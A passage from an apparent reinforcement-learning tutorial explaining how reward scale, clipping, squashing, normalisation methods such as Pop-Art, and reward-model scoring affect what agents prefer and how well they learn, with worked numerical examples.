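|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.5 | Gamble | 10% |
| Square roots | 1 | 0.47 | Certain prize | 32% |
| Clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.15 | Certain prize | 100% |

Taking square roots of the rewards leaves the larger prize ahead, at 3.16 to 1, and clipping them makes the two prizes equal. The original gamble was attractive only because its prize was ten times as large, and both changes reduce that ratio.

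Whether gambling is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. If the rewards count parcels, an agent that always takes the certain prize delivers about 100 in 100 attempts, while one that always gambles delivers about 150. But a designer who would turn down the gamble should not have set the larger reward to 10.

Clipping rewards can also remove the incentive to do a task well. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes a simplified bowling game in which each episode is one throw and the reward is the number of pins knocked down. If rewards are clipped at 1, a strike earns no more than a single pin, so every policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

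Taking the square root of each reward, or clipping it, can change which outcome is preferred even when nothing is left to chance, because rewards add up. One reward of 10 is better than four rewards of 1. With square roots, the totals are about 3.16 and 4, and with each reward clipped to at most 1, they are 1 and 4, so the four small rewards are preferred in both cases.

Pohlen and colleagues avoid this second problem by squashing the value estimates and leaving the rewards alone. Their curve, for positive numbers, is

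squashed value = √(value + 1) − 1 + 0.01 × value

At each update, the algorithm undoes the squashing of the next estimate, adds the reward and squashes the total. The single reward of 10 then has a squashed value of 2.42, and the four rewards of 1 together have 1.28, so the single reward is correctly preferred. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same when neither the environment nor the rewards involve chance.

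Their proof doesn't extend to gambles because the algorithm averages after squashing. In the example above, the certain prize has a squashed value of 0.42. The gamble has a squashed value of 2.42 with probability 0.15, or 0.36 on average, so the agent takes the certain prize, just as it did with square roots.

An agent can learn from small numbers without distorting preferences. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1, like water filling a row of buckets that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 10 fills the first three buckets and 37.5% of the fourth, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 10. The agent learns a separate value for each bucket, multiplies it by the bucket's size, and adds the results. The gamble's average returns to 1.5, provided there are enough buckets for the largest reward.

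### Rewards as exchange rates

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel and −100 for each breakage. One more trip, with one parcel and a probability p of breaking something, adds 1 − 100p to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile if p is below 1%. If a breakage also means losing the reward for the parcel, the limit is 1/101, or about 0.99%. Driving faster to deliver two more parcels an hour would make up for one extra breakage every 50 hours.

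A designer who chose a penalty of −100 only because it looked severe enough has still set the rate at which the agent trades that outcome against others. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated the rates implied by published reward functions for self-driving cars. They studied ten papers closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. In seven of those nine, a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed earned more reward than a car that stayed parked.

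Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If a 10-kilometre trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −900 and staying parked earns 0, driving breaks even at nine successful trips per crash. Nine full trips and one half trip make 95 kilometres, so the reward function ranks driving above staying parked for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres per collision. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would require a crash penalty of about 10 million.

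None of the nine reward functions set a higher safety standard than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would have been acceptable. Real-world safety is irrelevant to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but it matters for the other eight.

One defence of small crash penalties is that a huge penalty would teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves. A penalty chosen to help the car learn early in training doesn't measure how bad a crash is. Many of these penalties seem to have been chosen to make training work, since all eight research teams that described their design process had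 adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

### How often and how soon

The size of a reward shows only how much a single event counts at a given moment. A reward of 0.05 given as a hint on every step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps, which is more than a final reward of 10.

Delay can also outweigh size. With a gamma of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 22 steps is worth slightly less than a reward of 1 now. With a gamma of 0.99, that takes 230 steps. Suppose careless packing lets the delivery robot deliver one more parcel now but is certain to break something 50 steps later. With a gamma of 0.9, the breakage counts as −100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.5, so careless packing is better. With a gamma of 0.99, it counts as about −60, so careful packing is better.

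The length of a step matters for the same reason. If an engineer makes the robot act ten times a second instead of once and leaves gamma at 0.9, the breakage is 500 steps away and discounting leaves it almost no weight. Working out an exchange rate therefore requires the rewards, the discount factor, the step length and the rules for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues found all of these in only one of the ten papers they examined and had to ask the researchers behind the other nine. Their own crash figures leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

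### Scores from different games and agents

Rewards from two tasks have no common unit unless someone defines one. In the Atari game *Pong*, scoring a point gives a reward of 1. Rewards in *Atlantis* are roughly 1,000 times as large, according to Dann and Thangarajah, so adding up an agent's scores in the two games would mostly measure its skill at *Atlantis*.

Researchers usually convert each score to a human-normalised one:

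100 × (agent's score − random score) / (average human's score − random score)

Human-normalized scores set random play at 0% and average human play at 100%. If random play scores 200 points in a game and the average person scores 1,200, an agent that scores 2,200 gets 200%. Multiplying every score in the game by 1,000 wouldn't change that percentage.

The formula replaces each game's units with the gap between random and human play, which may be small in one game and large in another. An average over many games still counts a percentage point as equally valuable in all of them. In results from Pohlen and colleagues on 42 games, an agent called Ape-X DQN averaged 1,770% and an older one called Rainbow averaged 1,022%, but Ape-X DQN did at least as well as the average person in only 31 games, compared with 32 for Rainbow. A few enormous scores can raise an average without any improvement elsewhere,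 so researchers often report the median too. The medians here were 421% for Ape-X DQN and 231% for Rainbow.

The sizes of two agents' rewards can be compared only if both are measured in the same unit. Suppose two companies' robots meet at a narrow door, and a controller lets through whichever would lose more return by waiting. Doubling all of one robot's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged but makes it go first more often. Neither robot's behaviour when alone shows which scale is fair. The companies would have to agree on a unit, such as the amount of money a minute's delay costs.

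### Scores for different prompts

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from pairs of answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, every answer has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its strength divided by the total strength of the pair. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, then

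chance that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If two outcomes have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring outcome has a 73% chance; a gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the gaps between its scores make the choices people made as likely as possible.

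Scores of 3 and 2 fit people's choices between two answers as well as scores of 103 and 102. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the fit either, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. So a tax answer that scores 7 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 4. A score also isn't the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that software that needs this probability, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to send, has to convert the scores first.

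These unknown constants do no harm when the scores serve as rewards, as long as the language model can't choose its prompts, because they add the same amount to every policy's average reward. But the sizes of the gaps matter, since training for the highest average reward will give up a gap of 1 on one prompt to gain a gap of 2 on another.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes the size of the gaps between scores, because doubling every score would change its predictions. A predicted 73% chance that people prefer one answer would become 88%. But a gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which may differ from how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two comparisons in which nearly everyone would agree on the better answer. The worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake in one and contains dangerous medical advice in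 the other, yet the model assigns the same large gap to both.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which answer won each comparison can always find the language model a developer would most prefer. Suppose one model fixes the medical error, which is worth 100, and another makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins more comparisons, and only the sizes of the improvements show that the first is better.

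In practice the choices contain even less information, because most datasets include each pair only once, so we can't measure how often people prefer one response to the other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward model must then infer the strength of a preference by generalising from other comparisons. If people usually split on differences of tone and agree on differences of fact, a network can learn larger reward gaps for facts, but it still can't separate the spelling mistake from the medical one.

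One remedy is to ask people directly how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. Replacing a non-answer about data structures with a full one was worth 6.34, and a more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That is good evidence that people state these amounts with some consistency, though the model trained on them had an advantage in predicting them.

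Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts before combining the five people's answers. This rescaling is harmless for one person's answers, but using it to combine several people's answers means choosing how much each person counts. It gives someone who finds every difference trivial the same influence as someone who finds many of them serious.

Kaufmann and colleagues use indirect evidence of how strong a preference is, such as how fast a person chose. Quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences, but some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks comparisons by strength only within groups, such as one person's answers. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

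Sometimes no set of scores fits people's choices. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so A is 2 above C and should beat it 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, the model can't reproduce all three figures. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can also mislead when they fit well. If hurried readers favour a familiar format, the scores will reflect that habit, and an answer with a better layout can outscore one with better content.

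### How far apart two reward functions are

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for the same event differ by 999 but can represent the same goal in different units, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 differ by only 0.002 but represent opposite goals.

Comparing the behaviour of agents trained on each reward function can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user ranks three places A, B, C from best to worst, but a learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either ranking goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the place the user likes least.

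Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential-based bonus, which can't affect the best policy, and then measures the correlation between what is left, which ignores scale. To remove the bonus, it replaces the reward for each move with

reward + gamma × average reward for leaving the next situation − average reward for leaving the current one − gamma × overall average

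Suppose a robot moves between a depot and a shop, gamma is 0.9, and ending a move in the shop earns 1. A second designer adds a bonus based on a potential of 10 for the shop and 0 for the depot:

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Either one after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Shop to shop | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

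For the second reward function, the average for leaving the depot is 5, the average for leaving the shop is −5 and the overall average is 0. The corrected reward for moving from depot to shop is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The corrected columns are identical, so their correlation is 1. EPIC defines distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation, so the distance here is 0. Reward functions with opposite goals have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1.

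EPIC can detect differences in reward size that affect the best policy only when the agent's moves can fail. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a small grid, called Path and Cliff. Both have the same best policy if every move works as intended, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to take a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

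The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves one samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one everywhere except at a rarely visited spot, where it gave a larger reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true rewards was 0.017 with random moves, almost 0 with an expert's moves, and 0.397 with a mixture of both. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true rewards.

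EPIC's averages can also include moves that are impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward model's outputs for such moves may be wrong because the model was never trained on them.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later family of methods that takes the environment's probabilities into account. These methods remove potential-based bonuses and any difference that averages out over what happens after an action, so they treat the gamble above, which gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.15, as identical to an action that always gives 1.5. They then divide each reward function by a measure of its size and calculate the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also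 prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from using one reward function in place of the other.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between the distance each method computed and the return lost was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, although the method still put four alternatives in the expected order.

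STARC is more accurate because it ties the comparison to one environment. If the gamble's chance of success drops from 15% to 5%, its average falls to 0.5 while the fixed payment stays at 1.5, and two reward functions that were equivalent now favour different actions. EPIC doesn't use those probabilities, so it would have rated the two functions as different from the start.

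## Why does the size of rewards affect how well an algorithm learns?

An algorithm can learn a task from one reward function and fail to learn it from another that ranks every policy in the same order. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but the learning rate, the network's starting values and any limit on the size of an update stay the same.

### Learning rates and starting values

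The corridor robot learns its one-move task in square 4 using REINFORCE, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no baseline. Moving right still earns 1, but moving left now earns 0.5. If the robot goes left first, its weight changes by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.125, and the probability of going right falls from 0.5 to 0.469. A few more attempts can easily reverse this drop.

If every reward is 1,000 times as large, the same first move changes the weight by −125. The probability of going right falls below 10⁻⁵⁴, so the robot will effectively never learn that going right is better. If every reward is a thousandth of its original size, the change is −0.000125, and the robot needs about 1,000 times as many attempts to learn as much.

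Changing the learning rate by the opposite factor would undo either problem exactly. But the engineer would have to know in advance how large the returns will be, and returns change as the agent improves. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) plotted scores from 57 Atari games, which varied by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between games and often changed greatly between early and late training.

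If a Q-learning table starts at 0, rescaling the rewards doesn't change which actions the agent prefers. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies every temporal-difference error and every entry by 1,000, so the highest entry in each square is the same one as before. With any other starting value, rescaling can change the agent's choices. For example, if both estimates start at 5 for the earlier machine with levers that give 1 and 2, each pull lowers an estimate, so the agent tries both levers and soon settles on the better one. If the levers give 10 and 20 instead, and the agent pulls the worse one first, that lever's estimate rises from 5 to 7.5. The other estimate is still 5, so the agent never tries the better lever.

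Engineers can also exploit this sensitivity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues trained a Q-learning network to adjust a setting of a running genetic algorithm, and found that the network explored too little. To encourage exploration, they added a constant to every reward, as Sun and colleagues had in their maze. They calculated the constant from the rewards, so nobody had to choose a new one for each problem size. The trained policy performed about as well as one that other researchers had derived mathematically.

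### Why a network's lower layers are more sensitive

Rescaling affects a deep network more than a single weight. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, derive the reason from the formula for an ordinary gradient update. A network with two weights is enough to show it:

prediction = upper weight × lower weight × input

If training minimises the squared error, the updates are

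change in upper weight = learning rate × error × lower weight × input

change in lower weight = learning rate × error × upper weight × input

Suppose the input and the lower weight are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the network currently predicts 80% of its target:

| Target | Upper weight | Error | Change in upper weight | Change in lower weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.000000016 |
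| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 16,000 |

Doubling the target from 1 to 2 doubles the change in the upper weight, which is appropriate because that weight has to end up twice as large. But it quadruples the change in the lower weight, because both the error and the upper weight have doubled. The lower weight doesn't need to grow, since the larger upper weight already doubles the output.

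With a target of 1,000, a single update moves the lower weight from 1 to about 16,000, which erases any earlier learning. With a target of 0.001, the lower weight hardly moves. The same learning rate is therefore far too high for the first task and far too low for the second.

### What Adam corrects

Most deep-learning engineers don't use the plain update above. They use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (the slope that sets the direction and size of the update) and of its square. It then changes the weight by

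learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times as large, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the update stays almost the same.

Adam stops correcting for gradient size once the gradients are as small as ε. If ε is 0.001, a steady gradient of 1 gives an update of 0.999 times the learning rate, but one of 0.000001 gives only 0.001 times the learning rate. On 12 Atari games, Schaul and colleagues found that losses above roughly 1 all led to updates of about the same size, while smaller losses led to smaller updates. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, their agent played about as well as one choosing moves at random, whatever learning rate they tried.

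Adam's updates are all of similar size, so an output that starts near 0 needs many more of them to reach −10,000 than to reach −10. The Atari game *Skiing* gives a large negative reward on every step, and Schaul and colleagues' agent could take 500 million frames of play just to get its average value estimate right. When they started the output near the average return instead, the agent passed human level within 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for an earlier agent, Agent57.

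When a network learns several tasks at once, one task can dominate the updates even with Adam. Adam rescales the total gradient for each weight, so if one task contributes 1,000 to that total and another contributes 1, the second still has almost no influence.

### How DQN clipped its rewards

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented DQN, which combined Q-learning with a deep network. It learned to play a varied set of Atari games from the screen image, with the same settings for every game. Sharing settings was difficult because the games' rewards differ so much in size. In *Pong*, rewards range from -1 to 1, while in *Ms. Pac-Man* a ghost can be worth 1,600.

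DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, and did the same to the temporal-difference errors. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a dot in *Ms. Pac-Man* at 10 points and a cherry at 100. After clipping, a dot, a cherry and a ghost all earn 1, so the agent has no more reason to chase a ghost than to eat a dot. In a game where most rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score as often as possible rather than as much as possible.

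Clipping doesn't fully equalise the games either, because returns also depend on how often rewards arrive, as Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. With a gamma of 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 on every step has values near 100, while one that gives a reward of 1 every thousand steps has an average value of about 0.1.

### Pop-Art

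Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without tuning the learning rate for every game. Their method, Pop-Art, normalises the targets that the network learns to predict and does not change the rewards. It is named after its two steps, "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

The "Art" step keeps running estimates of the targets' average and spread, and trains the network on

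normalised target = (target − average) / spread

To get a value in the game's own units, the algorithm multiplies the network's output by the spread and adds the average.

On its own, this step would distort the network's existing value estimates. Suppose the average is 10 and the spread is 2, and the network outputs 1.5 for some situation, which means a value of 2 × 1.5 + 10 = 13. A large reward elsewhere in the game then raises the average to 12 and the spread to 4. The same output now means a value of 4 × 1.5 + 12 = 18, although nothing has changed in that situation.

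The "Pop" step prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment:

new weights = old weights × old spread / new spread

new bias = (old spread × old bias + old average − new average) / new spread

The bias is the constant that the last layer adds to its output. In the example, the output changes from 1.5 to 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 + 12 is 13 again. The same correction applies to every situation, so changing the scale leaves all the predictions unchanged.

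The algorithm updates its running estimates of the targets' average and spread before it trains on a new target, so it scales down even the first very large one. If each new target has a weight of β in these estimates, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. With a β of 0.0001, that limit is about 100, however large the reward.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to leaving the targets unchanged and dividing the lower layers' updates by the square of the targets' spread. Doubling the spread therefore no longer quadruples those updates. Adam rescales the last layer's updates too, whereas this method lets the last layer grow to match the targets.

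A small test showed why both steps matter. A network had to output the values of binary numbers. These were below 1,024, except that every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed such a small learning rate to stay stable on the large answers that it barely improved between them. With "Art" alone, the network learned faster, but its errors on the smaller numbers jumped after each large answer. Pop-Art, which uses both steps, did much better than either. RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser related to Adam, did about as badly as plain gradient descent.

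### What happened without clipping

In the main test, van Hasselt and colleagues ran Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games with reward clipping, without it, and with Pop-Art in its place. They measured the median gradient size in each game and the range of these medians that covered 95% of the games. Without clipping, the range spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit every game. The range spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art, from roughly 1 to 20.

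The effect on scores was much less clear. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On the human-normalised scale, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points and the average was 34, so the average gain came mostly from large improvements in some games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more.

On *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent scored lower than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead and so kept the Pop-Art agent from using the true rewards well.

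Clipping seems to suit Atari because the games' designers usually gave points for things worth doing often. When Schaul and colleagues compared clipping with three other scaling methods in 2021, clipping had the highest average score, even though it makes some games impossible to solve. In some of their runs of *Ms. Pac-Man*, an agent trained to maximize clipped rewards scored more points than one trained to maximize points directly. Such a result depends on how people designed these games, and there is no reason to expect it in a warehouse or a power station.

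Normalisation helps far more when one network has to learn all the games together. Hessel and colleagues trained a single network on 57 games with IMPALA, a system that collects experience from many copies of the games at once. IMPALA updates the policy much as REINFORCE does, so the size of each update is proportional to the returns, and high-scoring games dominate the shared weights. They gave each game its own average and spread, and normalised both the value updates and the policy updates. The median human-normalised scores were:

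| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The network learned almost nothing in the typical game without clipping or normalisation. Pop-Art allowed it to learn from the original rewards with little loss in performance.

### When rewards grow within one task

Pop-Art uses a single scale for each task, which is a weakness when rewards grow as the agent makes progress. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called *Ponglantis* to show this. It begins as *Pong* and turns into *Atlantis* after the player scores ten points. Rewards in *Atlantis* are about 1,000 times as large.

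The Pop-Art agent never got far beyond the *Pong* phase, probably because the measured spread jumped as soon as the agent started to reach *Atlantis*. Dividing every target by the new spread made the differences between good and bad moves in *Pong* too small to learn from. The agent then had trouble winning the points it needed to reach *Atlantis* again.

A rare extreme reward can cause similar trouble. The score counter in *Asterix* has six digits and resets to 0 at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In tests by Schaul and colleagues, Pop-Art's scale jumped after each such reward, and the agent's play repeatedly collapsed.

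Their own method, return-based scaling, calculates its scale from everything the agent has ever experienced, so one spike changes it much less. It divides each temporal-difference error by σ, where

σ² = variance of rewards + variance of gamma × average squared return

The discount factor, gamma, has a variance because the method counts it as 0 on the last step of each episode. The method divides the errors by σ. Doubling every reward doubles both the errors and σ, so the scaled errors stay the same.

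The second term covers cases that simpler methods miss. Suppose every reward is 1, every episode lasts 100 steps and there is no discount. The rewards don't vary, so scaling by their spread would divide by zero. But the returns fall from 100 at the first step to 1 at the last, and the network has to learn how far away the end is. The average squared return is 3,383.5 and the variance of gamma is 0.0099, so σ is about 5.8.

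Dividing the errors by their own spread can make learning unstable. As the network improves, the errors and their spread shrink, and dividing by an ever smaller number magnifies the remaining noise. In a toy problem where the correct prediction was always zero, this method learned quickly at first, but then its error jumped a thousandfold, and the same pattern kept repeating.

On Atari, return-based scaling made little difference to an ordinary agent with one value estimate, probably because Adam already handled most of the scaling. It made a large difference when the network learned ten estimates at once, one for each combination of five discount factors with either clipped or original rewards. Before scaling, changing the discount factor alone typically changed the loss by a factor of about 100. These results come from one run per game, but with ten estimates, the difference between scaling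 and not scaling was large on every measure Schaul and colleagues reported.

### Squashing the values

The methods so far divide by a number, which treats large and small targets alike. Squashing compresses large values more than small ones. Pohlen and colleagues' square-root curve does this to the value estimates. For positive values, their formula adds 0.01 × value to √(value + 1) − 1, and some later agents replace the 0.01 with another small constant, ε (not the same one as Adam's). To undo the squashing, write t for √(value + 1). The formula becomes a quadratic equation in t, and solving it gives

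value = ((√(1 + 4ε × (squashed value + 1 + ε)) − 1) / (2ε))² − 1

For negative values, the curve and its inverse apply to the size of the number, and the minus sign goes back on afterwards.

A logarithm compresses even more strongly. Murphy gives the formula for symlog, which for positive values is the natural logarithm of the value plus 1. Its inverse, symexp, is e raised to the power of the squashed value, minus 1. With an ε of 0.001, the two curves compare as follows:

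| Original value | Square-root curve | Symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 13.8 |

Both curves bring large values closer together, but neither enlarges small ones, so a task whose values are all around 0.001 is as hard to learn after squashing as before.

Stronger compression also magnifies errors when the algorithm reverses the compression. If the compressed estimate of a value of 1,000 is 0.1 too high, the recovered value is about 6 too high with the square-root curve and about 105 too high with symlog. Dann and Thangarajah note that the proof that repeated updates converge requires a limit on this magnification. The ε term provides that limit for the square-root curve, but a logarithm has no such limit.

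The square-root curve became the usual way to learn from unclipped rewards on Atari. *Agent57* (2020) uses it to make values easier for a network to approximate. Pohlen and colleagues' own agent beat the average person in 40 of 42 games, but human demonstrations and an extra term that stabilised training also contributed.

In *Ponglantis*, an agent with the square-root curve made some progress in the *Atlantis* phase, unlike the Pop-Art agent. Both failed at *Exponential Pong*, where each point the player wins doubles the size of all later rewards, up to about a million times the original. Dann and Thangarajah's bucket method worked much better because the agent learns about small and large rewards separately.

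### Predicting a distribution over bins

Squashing returns also undervalues gambles, because the network averages the squashed numbers instead of the original returns. If a situation leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, its value is 500, but converting the squashed average back to the original scale gives only about 31 with symlog and 273 with the square-root curve.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent, Dreamer, that avoids this. Its network outputs a probability for each of a row of bins, rather than the value itself. The bins are close together near zero and much further apart among large numbers. The estimate is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities. If the network assigns half its probability to 0 and half to 1,000, the estimate is 500, which is the correct average.

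To train such a network, the algorithm must turn each target into probabilities. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two nearest bins, giving more to the closer one. With bins at 0 and 1, a target of 0.35 becomes 65% on 0 and 35% on 1, so the average is still 0.35.

Predicting a probability for each of a set of value bins, instead of a single value, limits the size of the updates. With a squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a reward 1,000 times as large can produce a gradient 1,000 times as large. With bins, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so its size never exceeds 1.

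The engineer still has to choose a range, because bins can't represent a value outside it. Bins from −300 to 300 can't represent a value of 1,000, for example. Compressing values with the square-root curve first lets the same bins represent values up to about 58,700. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) tested such bins in PPO, a widely used algorithm that updates the policy in limited steps. A very wide range hurt learning, possibly because the network used only a few of the bins. Even when combined with symlog, the bins did worse on Atari than ordinary PPO.

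The way a target is spread over the bins also affects learning. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over several neighbouring bins, did better than the two-hot method. When the researchers added noise to the rewards in a fixed set of recordings, HL-Gauss also lost accuracy more slowly than squared error did. But when agents learned by playing Atari games, it beat squared error only if the games contained no randomness. Bins seem to help more in some settings than in others, and the scale of rewards still affects algorithms that use them.

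### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Disco103 is a learning rule found by automated search, whereas people designed all of the methods above. It has beaten human-designed rules on Atari. It uses the square-root curve with 601 bins and has a memory, a small recurrent network that carries information from one update to the next. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested whether that memory helps Disco103 handle rewards of different sizes.

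The main test was *Catch*, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied the rewards by seven factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and did 12 runs with each. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play, and a factor counted as usable if the score was at least 0.8. For comparison, Luo also trained A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, with and without Pop-Art:

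| Rewards multiplied by | Disco103 | Disco103, memory pinned to zero | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Disco103 was usable over the whole range, which covers six powers of ten. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the usable range shrank to three powers of ten, from 1 to 1,000, with only the smaller values becoming unusable.

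The range of six powers of ten is slightly uncertain, because the score of 0.828 only just passes. In a second set of 12 runs with the smallest rewards, on different hardware, the score was 0.68. But even if the true range is only five powers of ten, the memory makes a clear difference. With rewards at a hundredth of normal size, the scores were 0.977 with the memory and 0.012 without it.

Luo then copied memories from one run into another. A run with the smallest rewards scored 0.93 with a fixed memory from a run at the same scale, but 0.02 with one from a run with the largest rewards. When the memory from the largest-reward run could keep changing, the score rose to 0.53, so the memory apparently adapts to the scale of the rewards. Changing the bins made little difference, since the memory also restored learning from small rewards with two other arrangements.

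Results on other games were mixed. On a longer version of *Catch*, the usable range was only three powers of ten with the memory and two without it. On a simplified *Breakout*, the rule worked with rewards from a hundredth to a hundred times normal size, with or without the memory.

Pop-Art fixed A2C's problems with large rewards but not with small ones. Luo ruled out the explanation that a built-in minimum for the measured spread had interfered. Another possible cause is A2C's entropy bonus, which has a fixed weight of 0.01. The bonus could therefore outweigh rewards of 0.001 unless the normalisation also covers the policy's updates, as it did in Hessel and colleagues' version.

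### Choosing among equivalent rewards

If many reward functions have the same best policy, a designer can choose the one that is easiest to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a pool of lava, with every reward between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy the best one. They ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent's preferred action was the intended one. The counts differed widely, even though all 5,000 reward functions have the same best policy.

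Sowerby and colleagues link the differences to two properties. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is wide, a small error in the estimates is less likely to change which action looks best. In the five-square corridor, with a reward of 1 at the exit and a gamma of 0.9, going right from square 1 is worth 0.729 and going left is worth 0.656, so the gap is 0.073. If each step instead earns −1 and the exit earns nothing extra, going right is worth −3.44 and going left is worth −4.10. The best policy is the same, but the gap is now 0.66, nine times as wide.

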